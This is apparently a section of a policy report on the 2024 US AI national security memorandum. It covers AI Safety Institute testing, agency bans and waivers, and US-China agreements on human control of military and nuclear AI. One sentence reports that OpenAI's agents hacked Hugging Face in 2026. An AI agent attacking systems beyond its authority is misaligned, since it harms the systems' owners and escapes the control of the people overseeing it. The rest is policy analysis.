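On 20 November 2024, less than four weeks after the memorandum instructed agencies to cooperate, AISI set up a standing taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents it as a way to carry out the memorandum. AISI chaired the taskforce, and its first members came from the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments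 and red-teaming. The taskforce continued after the change of government and AISI's renaming in 2025, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

### Too few people and unclear roles

Colin Shea-Blymyer found AISI short of money and staff but still thought it was the natural place for these tasks. In the CSET reactions, he said that testing models, developing benchmarks and judging whether safeguards work are very technical jobs that need top talent. AISI would also need people who knew how to deal with other agencies. Whether it could hire them depended on Congress and the next administration.

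His remark that AISI had so far only produced guidance was slightly out of date. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that AISI had already tested the upgraded Claude. His point about capacity still holds, since NIST said both sets of findings were preliminary partly because of limited time and "finite resources".

He also worried that if AISI was the government's contact for AI companies, it might end up fielding complaints from vendors whose products an agency had stopped using. Section 3.3(d) partly deals with this by leaving each agency to decide whether a system is suitable for its own national security work. But a vendor that has lost a contract may not care about this division of responsibility, and will probably still call its contact at AISI.

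The division of work between AISI and the NSA was less clear. Both were to test models for the same cyber dangers, the NSA with classified information and AISI without it, and the memorandum has no rule for whose judgement prevails if they disagree about how dangerous a model is. NSA experts helped AISI interpret the results of its o1 test, which suggests that the two could work together, but they had no public disagreement to resolve.

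AISI also had an incentive to soften its reports, because it needed OpenAI's and Anthropic's permission for future tests. More money would not have removed that incentive. There is no sign that AISI softened its reports, and it published the embarrassing result about Claude's safeguards.

### Testing inside the national security system

AISI remained a civilian office, but Biden tied it closely to the agencies that deal with weapons and spying. There is a strong practical case for this when testing requires secret knowledge. Someone without a clearance can't write a good test of whether a model knows how to build a nuclear weapon, because much of the information needed to check its answers is classified. The NSA's experience of real cyber operations can also help testers distinguish the ability to solve competition puzzles from skills that an attacker would value.

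Testing for threats to the country could also have political appeal, even among opponents of regulation. Daniel Castro, one of those opponents, liked AISI's tests, and trade groups asked Congress to make AISI permanent. This is only indirect evidence that linking testing to security would win support from both parties, since neither Castro nor the trade groups had a vote in Congress.

The main drawbacks are secrecy and a narrower idea of safety. Section 3.3 doesn't require anyone to publish test results, and the annual reports go to the president. AISI still published enough about its methods for outsiders to criticize them. Outsiders can't do this for classified tests, so they can't tell how good the tests were or how a company responded to a warning. For tests involving nuclear weapons, secrecy may be unavoidable, because a published test could itself teach someone to build a bomb. The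 case for secrecy is weaker for tests of a model's failures in ordinary use.

Both the memorandum and the tests that followed gave less attention to people's rights than to security threats. Biden told AISI that its tests should also cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression "as appropriate". But his order to test the first two models lists only cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomous harm, and leaves it to AISI to add other subjects. Neither published test has a section on people's rights, and NIST's list of subjects for TRAINS includes conventional military capabilities but not discrimination or privacy. Given how few staff AISI had, it was defensible to start with the dangers that could kill the most people, but that meant the tests would do little for someone whom a flawed system had wrongly flagged as a threat.

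Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue more broadly that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced the engineering meaning of safety with a looser one. An engineer starts with a particular system in a particular setting, asks how it could fail and hurt people, and shows that the risk is below a level society has accepted. For example, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West think democratic institutions should set such limits, and technical experts should only measure the risk.

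General tests of what a model can do don't fit this method. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast them with aviation, where regulators approve specific aircraft designs rather than testing vehicles in general. They fear that commanders will treat a model's score on puzzles as evidence that it can select targets or analyse intelligence, and that company secrecy and military classification will hide the resulting mistakes. They blame talk of an arms race with China for making this seem acceptable.

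Their paper is about military uses of AI, and its main text mentions neither the memorandum nor the American AISI. The paper's main criticism doesn't apply directly to section 3.3, because AISI was not supposed to certify anything for the battlefield, and AISI said in its report on o1 that it was not judging the model to be safe. They also dismiss autonomous harm by AI models as speculative, but that is harder to maintain since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026. Testing for misuse is worth doing even if it isn't safety testing in the engineer's sense, because a model that reliably helped people make pathogens would be dangerous even if it worked well.

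Two of their points do apply. Biden didn't set a level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back, so AISI could measure a model's abilities but had no agreed threshold to compare them with. A busy official could also easily read "tested by the AI Safety Institute" as a promise that a system was safe to use, but AISI's tests didn't cover that question. Section 3.3(d) left it to the agency that wanted the system.

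## Limits on the government's own use of AI

Biden could impose rules on agencies using AI that he could not impose on its developers. He did so in section 4.2 of the memorandum, and the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) sets out the details. No agency could waive the Framework's nine bans, even when they conflicted with a mission. For other risky uses, a single official in each agency could set aside any of the required safeguards for up to a year at a time, after putting the reasons in writing.

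### Which AI the rules covered

In section 4.2, Biden made agency heads responsible for nine kinds of risk from their agencies' AI, including danger to life, discrimination, foreign tampering and staff who don't understand a system's limits. He left the details to the Framework so that the Deputies Committee, a group of second-ranking officials from the main departments, could revise them without a new memorandum. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked on science policy in the Biden White House, approved of this in the Just Security collection because it let the rules change with the technology. A later administration could also loosen the rules without the president's signature.

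The Framework applies to AI that is part of a "national security system", a legal term that roughly covers government computer systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. Other government AI came under civilian rules that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had issued in March 2024. The ACLU complained at the time that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement significantly undercut those rules. The Brennan Center feared a "two-tiered" approach.

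The Framework closed much of this gap with safeguards that resemble OMB's. But Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center pointed out in the Just Security collection that outsiders couldn't tell which rules applied to which programmes, so they could hardly judge the safeguards.

### Nine bans and their exceptions

| Agencies may not use AI to | Limit on the ban |
|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising their legal rights | Applies only if that is the sole basis |
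| Suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer | Applies only if unlawful |
| Disadvantage people by ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits | Applies only if unlawful |
| Infer a person's emotional state | Exempts lawful and justified reasons |
| Infer religion, ethnicity, politics or similar traits from biometrics | Applies only if biometrics are the sole basis |
| Estimate civilian casualties before a strike | Exempts systems with rigorous testing and trained oversight |
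| Decide a person's immigration status or entry to the country | Applies only to final decisions |
| Issue intelligence reports based solely on AI | Exempts reports with a clear warning |
| Remove humans from presidential decisions on nuclear weapons | None |

The bans on suppressing speech and on discrimination add little, since they forbid only what the law already forbids. All nine bans also depend on the agency's "intent or purpose", so they don't cover a system that disadvantages an ethnic group by mistake. However, the safeguards for high-impact uses require agencies to look for that kind of error.

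Patel and the ACLU's Patrick Toomey objected to the word "solely" in the ban on targeting people for exercising their rights. Patel wrote that an agency can usually find some other reason for its interest in a person. Toomey said that the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI had long got around such restrictions by citing an additional purpose, "however vague or unfounded".

The ban covers only targeting based "solely" on protected speech, so one weak additional reason is enough to escape it. The drafters' caution has some merit, because investigators sometimes have good reason to look at what a suspect has said or which groups he has joined, and a ban on any use of that information would stop them. But the drafters could have banned targeting in which protected speech was a principal reason, much as they defined high-impact AI by whether its output is "a principal basis" for a decision.

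The conditional bans are stronger than they look because, as the Arms Control Association noted, waivers don't apply to prohibited uses. A commander who wants AI to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill can't get a waiver to skip the testing, even if the strike is urgent. An official could have waived the tests if the drafters had put casualty estimates on the high-impact list instead.

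Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024) concluded that the policy regulated sensitive uses rather than banning them. It also noted that neither document put significant new restrictions on autonomous weapons, the main worry of many arms-control campaigners. The drafters left those weapons to a Pentagon directive, which officials had revised in 2023 to restrict but not prohibit them.

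### High-impact uses and the officials in charge

Agencies had to check whether each existing or planned use of AI was high impact, a category covering decisions that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, people's rights or safety. They also had to presume that AI was high impact if it controlled or significantly influenced certain activities, including labelling someone a suspected terrorist, tracking people in real time by biometrics alone, handling materials that might become chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and releasing malicious software that can spread without human oversight.

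For some activities, such as social media monitoring, the drafters relied on a list in the rules for civilian agencies, which OMB later rescinded and replaced. They applied that list only to uses that take place in the United States, affect US persons or relate to immigration. An agency monitoring the posts of foreigners abroad would need to apply the safeguards only if its tool met the general definition or matched another item.

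By 23 December 2024, each agency had to have a chief AI officer and an AI governance board that included its privacy, legal and cybersecurity officials. Each agency also had to send the national security adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses of AI, with their purposes, benefits and risks, but didn't have to publish it. The safeguards were not due until 22 April 2025, three months after Biden left office and a little over a year before Trump replaced the memorandum.

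The chief AI officer has an awkward mix of duties. Under the White House rules, this official promotes AI inside the agency and to the public, removes barriers to its use, and oversees compliance with the safeguards. The officer also chairs the governance board or chooses who does, and may carry out the "independent" evaluation of a system if not directly involved in developing it. Only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver. Giving one official all these duties can at least settle disputes quickly, but it also lets the person responsible for promoting AI decide when a system can go without the safeguards.

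### A tool that recommends people for a watchlist

An intelligence agency might want a tool that reads travel records, messages and informants' reports, and recommends people for the terrorism watchlist. An analyst would review each recommendation and decide whether to nominate the person.

The agency first has to check whether the Framework bans the use. If the tool recommends adding a man to a watchlist partly because of his political posts and partly because he visited a region where a terrorist group is active, the ban on targeting doesn't apply, because the posts aren't the sole basis. The Framework bans AI from making final decisions about immigration, but not about watchlists.

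The tool is almost certainly high impact, because the list includes classifying someone as a suspected terrorist whenever the label could affect the person's liberty, job or ability to enter the country. If analysts usually follow the tool's recommendations, it significantly influences the outcome, and the agency has to presume that it is high impact, even if the agency argues that the tool only sorts names for an analyst.

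The agency then has to follow 12 minimum practices. It must write down what the tool is for, why it would work better than the alternatives and how it might fail. If the expected benefits don't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency should not use the tool. The agency must also judge the quality of the data. A vendor that won't share its training data has to describe the data well enough for the agency to judge their quality, a requirement that Patel welcomed.

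The agency must then test the tool in realistic conditions and check whether it performs worse for some groups, such as people whose names it has to match across alphabets. Someone who didn't help develop the tool must evaluate it "to the extent practicable". The agency also has to explain how it will measure and limit errors, but the Framework sets no maximum error rate.

A low error rate can still do a lot of harm, because terrorists are rare. In an invented example, the tool screens a million travellers, of whom 100 are real threats. If it catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one innocent traveller in a thousand, it will recommend about 1,090 people, about 1,000 of them innocent. Whether those people are treated as threats would then depend almost entirely on the analyst.

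For that reason the agency must train analysts in the tool's limits and guard against automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily. It must also say who is accountable for decisions, give staff a way to report problems, and keep monitoring the tool in use. However, the Framework calls for "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight", which does not clearly require a person to examine every name. It might be enough for a supervisor to watch the tool's general performance.

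If the agency wants to use the tool immediately after a terrorist attack, before it has finished testing, the chief AI officer can waive the tests. The officer must first consult the agency's civil-liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials", but none of them has a veto. The officer must also assess the risks of the specific tool and state in writing that the tests would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety; create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"; or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. In this case, the officer would probably cite the impediment to operations.

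| Who learns of the waiver | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Agency leadership | Its scope, reasons and evidence | Immediately |
| Department head and national security adviser | Its scope, reasons and evidence | Within three days |
| Readers of the civil-liberties office's report | Its scope, reasons and evidence, except what would expose sources and methods | Once a year |
| The public | The total number of waivers and how many are active | Once a year |
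| The person on the watchlist | Nothing | Never |

The chief AI officer can grant the waiver without the approval of the national security adviser, who hears about it afterward. The officer must review the waiver every year, and sooner if the agency's use of the tool changes significantly, but there is no limit on renewals.

### Agencies checking themselves

Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, wasn't surprised that the government had kept the right to waive safeguards. In the Just Security collection, she objected that intelligence agencies would run the waiver process and end up "grading" their own work, with no outside board to check them. The memorandum's whistleblower protections encouraged her, but she thought they were no substitute for proper oversight.

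Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, worried about what she calls a "double black box", in which agencies that work in secret use algorithms that are hard to understand. She thought officials would behave better if they had to justify their decisions to people not closely involved in the work, and she noted that the memorandum required no report to Congress. She suggested that the National Security Council lead an interagency review of high-impact operations, much as the government reportedly does for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. Under her proposal, agencies could skip the review only by meeting a high standard.

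Both were discussing the memorandum and described the Framework as still to come. The Framework didn't provide the outside board or the joint review. It did give Congress a limited way to learn about waivers, because the civil-liberties offices must describe every waiver in reports that a 2007 law requires them to send to congressional committees. Patel called this provision potentially important. But she said that such reports had often been "sanitized", with little detail, and that agencies might read the exception for sources and methods too broadly.

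Patel doubted internal oversight because of the record of the Department of Homeland Security, which already had a civil-rights office and a privacy office. According to Patel, these offices lacked authority and support from their leaders, and consistently failed to stop racial and religious profiling, surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs, and intelligence reports on journalists. She wanted some of the government's new AI experts to work for the oversight offices. That would have improved oversight with little effort, since an official who can't understand a test report is unlikely to challenge it successfully.

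Toomey also complained that people harmed by a system would get no notice or remedy. The Framework somewhat supports this charge, because it gives the government's own staff more protection. If AI informs a decision to deny an employee access to classified information, the agency has to tell the employee, as far as the law allows, and offer an appeal where practicable. A person on the watchlist has neither protection. The Framework suggests that oversight officials make sure their agency can handle complaints, but someone who keeps missing flights because of extra questioning can't know that an AI tool was involved. Like the memorandum, the Framework creates no right enforceable in court.

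Full notice could warn a real terrorist. Toomey allowed for this, saying that the timing and content of a notice might depend on the circumstances. An agency could wait until an investigation ended, or let an outside reviewer with a security clearance examine the case on the person's behalf. Neither he nor Patel asked agencies to make all their systems public. Both pointed to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch that was already looking at AI in national security. The memorandum and the Framework don't mention the board.

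The ACLU also said that the policy imposed "few substantive safeguards", according to the Arms Control Association. That is too harsh, because the policy requires 12 practices, two of which bar agencies from using a system that fails. The criticism is fairer when applied to the policy's standards, since agencies decide for themselves how much testing is enough and how much risk is acceptable.

Miller (2024), in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*, reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology shared the ACLU's concern about agencies policing themselves. Opinion on transparency was more mixed. DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary by ten experts for the Atlantic Council think tank, praised the requirement for unclassified reports as a strong step towards accountability. It also repeated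 the complaint that the bans were too narrow, but Toomey and Patel were among the ten experts, so this is hardly independent support.

Venkatasubramanian was more generous. He had helped write an earlier White House document on AI and people's rights that exempted national security, so he knew the drafters could easily have placed no limits on the agencies. He was encouraged that they had listed any prohibited uses, and credited them with going "a lot further" than required. He was still unsure whether the exceptions were for unusual cases or were broad enough to defeat the rules.

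### Limits that rivals don't share

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, who expected China to ignore American guardrails, worried that the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses could unduly limit useful national security work. He wanted officials to keep reviewing the lists because, he argued, it was too early to know all the advantages and disadvantages of a fast-changing technology. R Street's *Implications of Biden's national security memorandum for artificial intelligence*, published on the day the memorandum was released, called for the same continuing review, though it added that AI is not a panacea and that people should remain at the centre of cybersecurity.

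Pugh didn't name a prohibited use that he would allow, and it is hard to find one whose prohibition would put the United States at much of a disadvantage against China. The 12 practices are a more likely source of delay. A few months of testing could matter for a tool that finds enemy missile launchers, but it matters much less for a watchlist tool, because wrongly listing innocent people doesn't help the United States even if a rival is willing to do it. His argument therefore supports faster testing for some military systems better than it supports shorter lists of prohibitions and practices.

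Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a senior Pentagon job working on AI, thought the drafters had found the right balance. He told Breaking Defense that they had made clear what was not allowed while letting agencies quickly adopt systems they could show were safe. He also said the Pentagon had decades of experience developing AI and designing policies for its safe use. He had an obvious reason to praise a system he had helped to run, but his point about experience weakens the claim that testing must put American forces at a disadvantage.

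### Mission needs against safeguards

The waiver is the clearest example in the public text of officials accepting that a safeguard may have to be set aside. Biden's instruction to balance safeguards against the needs of the mission did not settle close cases, and the Framework lets the chief AI officer decide what counts as an unacceptable impediment.

The waiver clause is weaker evidence that Biden put winning the race first. None of the three grounds for a waiver mentions a rival or the American lead. Stopping a terrorist attack is a mission need unrelated to beating China, and one of the grounds is meant to protect people. For example, an agency might have to collect data on people's religion to test a tool for religious bias, and could reasonably decide that this would do more harm than good. OMB's civilian rules also allowed waivers, so the clause was not special to the national security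 agencies. A chief AI officer could still stretch "critical agency operations" to include adopting AI before China did, particularly after Sullivan had told the agencies to hurry.

The recording duties make that harder. The safeguard applies unless the chief AI officer signs a waiver, which superiors and perhaps Congress can read if something later goes wrong. This gives a cautious officer a reason to refuse a waiver, but it would do less to restrain one whose superiors all wanted the system in use.

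None of these critics discussed an easier way for an agency to avoid the safeguards than granting a waiver. If the agency decided that its watchlist tool did not significantly influence the analysts, the tool would not count as high impact and the safeguards would not apply. The agency wouldn't have to report that decision to the national security adviser or include the tool in its annual inventory, and the published number of waivers would stay at zero.

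## Arms control and cooperation with China

The Framework bound only American agencies. Limiting Chinese AI required China's agreement, which Biden left his officials free to seek without telling them what to ask for. His diplomats won a Chinese commitment on nuclear weapons a few weeks after he signed the memorandum, though most of the negotiating came earlier. The understandings the two governments have announced since then concern the use of AI in war and warnings about accidents, and do not limit how powerful a model either country may build.

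### What section 5 ordered

Section 5 of the memorandum begins by crediting the United States with helping to set up the regimes against the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It says AI will likewise need "new global norms and coordination mechanisms". Those weapons regimes rest on binding treaties, but section 5 doesn't propose one for AI.

Section 5 of the memorandum sets only one task with a deadline. The State Department had until 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office, to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI. The strategy had to cover allies, the United Nations, the G7 group of rich democracies and technical bodies, and include "guidance on engaging with competitors". This phrase is the only reference to rivals in section 5. It doesn't specify a subject for talks, and "engaging" could mean negotiating with China or competing with it for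 influence.

Biden was much more specific about allies. In section 4.1 he gave the Pentagon 150 days to study building and using AI with them. He asked for a list of possible partner countries, forums for approaching them, ideas for joint work, ways of testing shared systems, and existing agreements to build on. The White House gave a competitive reason for this work, writing that allies confer "significant advantages over competitors".

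The norms had to be as consistent as possible with American domestic policy, including the 2023 order, and with several international texts that the United States already supported, so American diplomats would mostly be asking other countries to adopt what the United States was doing anyway. Trump rescinded the 2023 order a month before the strategy was due, so the State Department lost one of its main models.

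The strategy had to advance the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. More than 40 countries joined the United States in endorsing it in November 2023, according to War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*. The Declaration isn't legally binding, though ignoring it may embarrass a government.

Biden couldn't make safety tests compulsory by memorandum, but he could have ordered diplomats to negotiate a treaty. Two-thirds of the Senate would have had to approve it, which was a reason to doubt it would succeed, but talks could have started without the Senate's approval. He did tell the government to "advance international agreements", which an ambitious official could have read as permission to pursue a treaty.

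An official who wanted to limit the development of frontier models would have had a harder time, because section 5 has no cap on computing power, no pause and no method for checking what another country is training. Such limits would also have clashed with the aim in section 3(a) of extending the American lead. If both countries had agreed to stop at a certain level, China could have caught up to that level and erased the lead. It was therefore much easier for the guidance on competitors to cover rules for using AI, or ways to avoid accidents, than a slowdown in the race.

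### The case for a binding treaty

Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law, thought voluntary norms were a useful start but saw a "significant legal gap" that only binding treaties could fill. In the Just Security collection, he urged the United States to lead work on a framework convention on military AI, in which governments first accept general duties and later add protocols on particular subjects. He suggested protocols for autonomous weapons and for other national security uses of AI.

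Chengeta criticized the Political Declaration for dealing only with international humanitarian law, the rules for how armies fight. It leaves out the law on when a state may use force at all, so it has little bearing on an AI system that advises a government on whether to attack. He also disliked its promise to "minimize unintended bias". He wrote that human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, and that it shouldn't matter whether anyone intended it.

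He was less fair to the memorandum when he wrote that it doesn't name the relevant branches of international law. In section 4.2(b), Biden required agencies to follow international humanitarian and human rights law, and the White House repeated this in the Framework. But these were instructions to American officials and placed no duty on other governments.

Chengeta's short commentary doesn't cover how inspectors would check compliance or why China would join. His proposed convention would have restricted how armies used AI but left developers free to make it more powerful, so it wouldn't have ended the race to build better AI. The Future of Life Institute's call for cooperation with strategic competitors came closer to addressing frontier models, but it was a general appeal, not a treaty plan.

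### How the memorandum looked from China

The state-run newspaper Global Times responded on 25 October 2024, the day after the memorandum came out. Li Baiyang, who teaches intelligence studies at Nanjing University, told the paper that the United States was putting up barriers to keep its technological advantage. He said Washington was also writing rules for AI and encouraging other nations to follow them, to gain influence over how the world governs the technology. He expected the spread of national security concerns into industrial policy to interfere with international cooperation, including with China.

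An unnamed security expert in Beijing was harsher, saying the United States was already using AI to collect intelligence while urging others not to misuse it. The expert said publishing rules would let Biden's team claim the moral high ground and "point fingers at others". The expert also predicted that Washington would refuse to work with countries that didn't accept its rules, which would leave lagging nations even further behind.

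A state newspaper chose both speakers, so their comments are better evidence of what Beijing was willing to print than of what Chinese leaders privately thought. Li's claim about the rules has some support, since section 5 told diplomats to promote norms that matched American policy. The prediction about refusing to cooperate has less support. Section 5 contains no order to exclude anyone, and Xi Jinping and Biden made a joint statement on AI the following month.

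American officials told CSIS that early strategy documents on nuclear weapons and space had directly inspired the memorandum. That link might have added to Chinese suspicion. Allen and Goldston give the example of NSC-68, a 1950 paper that recommended a massive build-up of nuclear and conventional arms in response to the Soviet nuclear programme. They call the analogy imperfect because Biden wasn't advocating such a build-up, but they use it to show that the administration saw the memorandum as a landmark strategy for a technology that would change everything.

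The comparison with NSC-68 is also imperfect for arms control. The American government owned its nuclear weapons, so it could later offer to limit them in exchange for Soviet limits. Private companies own the frontier AI models, so a president would need the power to restrain those companies before offering to slow their progress as part of a deal. However, the United States adopted a competitive strategy in NSC-68 and still signed several arms control agreements with the Soviet Union later in the Cold War.

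### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest restraint in Biden's two documents is the Framework's ban on agencies using AI to remove a human from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The ban is fairly broad because it covers informing those decisions as well as executing them. Software can sort radar and satellite data, but a person has to stay involved in the critical steps of telling the president whether an attack is under way.

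CSIS thought that Chinese readers might see this rule as complementing American diplomacy, and that officials from the two countries had probably discussed the subject when they met in Geneva in May 2024. The rule wasn't much of a concession, since the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review always to keep a human "in the loop". It also didn't slow the United States in the race to develop AI, but it now appeared in a White House document that Beijing could read.

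Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the Geneva meeting was the first of its kind and produced no significant results, although the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. In November 2024, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025), they also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety and international cooperation.

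Sullivan admits that the nuclear statement may look like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", because hardly anyone wants to give AI control of nuclear weapons. It still took more than a year to negotiate. He says the Chinese were inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that agreeing would distance China somewhat from Russia, which had opposed similar wording in international bodies. Sullivan has an interest in making the result sound important, but his account of Russian opposition does explain why such an uncontroversial principle took so long to agree.

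If the negotiations took more than a year, as he says, they began in 2023, well before Biden signed the memorandum, so defenders can't credit the memorandum with the statement. But critics who judge Biden's China policy by the five words in section 5 leave out its most successful part.

Brianna Rosen complained about the talk of winning in Sullivan's launch speech. Xi agreed to the statement only weeks later, so the speech evidently didn't wreck a deal that was nearly finished. One case isn't enough to tell whether such talk made other deals harder.

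The principle both presidents accepted is narrower than the American rule. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but doesn't mention the information behind that decision. Suppose an AI warning system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack, and a leader has six minutes to respond. If the leader orders a strike, a human has made the decision, so the government has complied with the wording of the statement.

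### Whether anyone could check

Neither government can easily find out whether the other is keeping this commitment. Satellite images can show missile silos but not how much a general relies on a computer's advice. Inspectors would have to examine the software and procedures of a nuclear command system, and no government is likely to show those to its main rival, because they would reveal how to disable the system. Even if inspectors were let in, the next software update could make their findings out of date. A brief from the Federation of American Scientists, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons.

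*Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that international agreements to limit AI in nuclear systems are unlikely, because checking compliance would be daunting "even with highly intrusive inspections". It recommends that each country reduce the risks from its own systems instead. Uses are safer when little is at stake, people have time to review the output, and operators can isolate the system if it fails. On this view, a national rule such as the Framework's is more practical than a treaty, and it doesn't require China's consent.

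A more basic problem is that governments haven't agreed on what human control means, according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It could mean that a person must approve each action ("in the loop") or only watches the system and steps in if necessary ("on the loop"). Biden and Xi could have used the same words to mean different arrangements. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) therefore suggests talks on exactly how much human control is needed, and on clear limits no country should cross.

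Another proposal, in War on the Rocks, is for governments to set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch. The article argues that promising to keep humans in the loop isn't enough, because AI can still speed up a crisis or introduce hidden errors. To set this limit, each government would at least have to estimate its own risk. But a rival would have no more reason to trust the estimate than to trust the promise, and there have been no accidental launches from which to calculate it.

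These studies are about AI and nuclear weapons in general, not Biden's memorandum, but they help to explain why section 5 asked for norms. If nobody can verify a simple promise about nuclear decisions, a promise to stop training a larger model would be difficult to verify too, though perhaps not in the same way, because large data centres are easier to see than software. This difficulty is a better defence of the lack of a cap on development than of the lack of a treaty on military AI, because governments can sign a treaty with weak verification if they expect each other to have good reasons to comply.

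They do have such reasons in the nuclear case, because a leader who hands a launch decision to a machine gives up power over the most important choice a government can make. Leaders would be most tempted to automate retaliation if they feared dying in a surprise attack before they could order it. A public commitment makes that option a little more embarrassing and gives officers who oppose it something to cite. This is useful, but much weaker than arms control with inspections.

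Sullivan gives four more reasons why the nuclear model fits AI badly:

- The same AI model can help with medical research and with an attack, whereas inspectors have long experience of separating nuclear power from nuclear weapons.
- The dangers include terrorists and AI systems that pursue the wrong aims, so an agreement between two states covers only part of the problem.
- Many competing companies drive American development, and they would have to take part in some of the discussions.
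- Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will improve, so negotiators don't know how powerful a technology they are trying to control.

He concludes that Washington and Beijing should hold regular senior-level talks while each "strives for the lead". He calls it deeply irresponsible for them to race without discussing the risks, but he doesn't ask either to stop racing. His position is consistent with the memorandum. Such talks are also the kind of cooperation most likely to reduce hostility without shortening the lead, which would lower the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model.

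### Talks in 2026

The two governments began a new set of AI talks under Trump. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that they had held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, so this was the first dialogue only under the trade arrangement. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

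Trump and Xi met in Washington the same week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and to continue the talks, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said would meet by November. China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that it was willing to keep talking but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

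In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Reuters also reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, Business Standard, 2026).

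Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but it isn't in any written statement from the meeting (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In a vaguer Chinese account, Xi told Trump that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

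| Commitment | Who made it | What humans must control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, October 2024 | United States | Critical steps in informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | Published rule for agencies |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Both countries | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint statement |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Both countries, by Bessent's account | Military decisions that use AI, especially major actions | No written text |

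The new understanding covers more than the earlier commitment but takes a weaker form. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and they have yet to decide what counts as a major military action, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations, in which case a human would be involved in every decision without really making it.

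Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same week as the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Like Sullivan, he wanted agreements on how to use AI while the United States stayed ahead in building it.

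UDN reported that the governments had set 27 November for the next round of the dialogue. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri, the critic of deregulation, proposed a more demanding subject in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?", 2026). He wanted the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would address the danger from frontier models more directly than any promise about military decisions.

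Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who also worked on nuclear arms control with Russia, said the modest results of the September summit might be near the most that US-China relations would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thought talks could build some confidence and help each government understand the risks.

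The incident channel is the most practical part of the new arrangement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack by AI that shuts down a hospital. A quick call could keep the other government from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. But Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first need to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Section 3.3 of Biden's memorandum would not have met the first condition because its approach was voluntary, and Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident that a company hasn't reported.

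## What survived the change of government, January 2025 to May 2026

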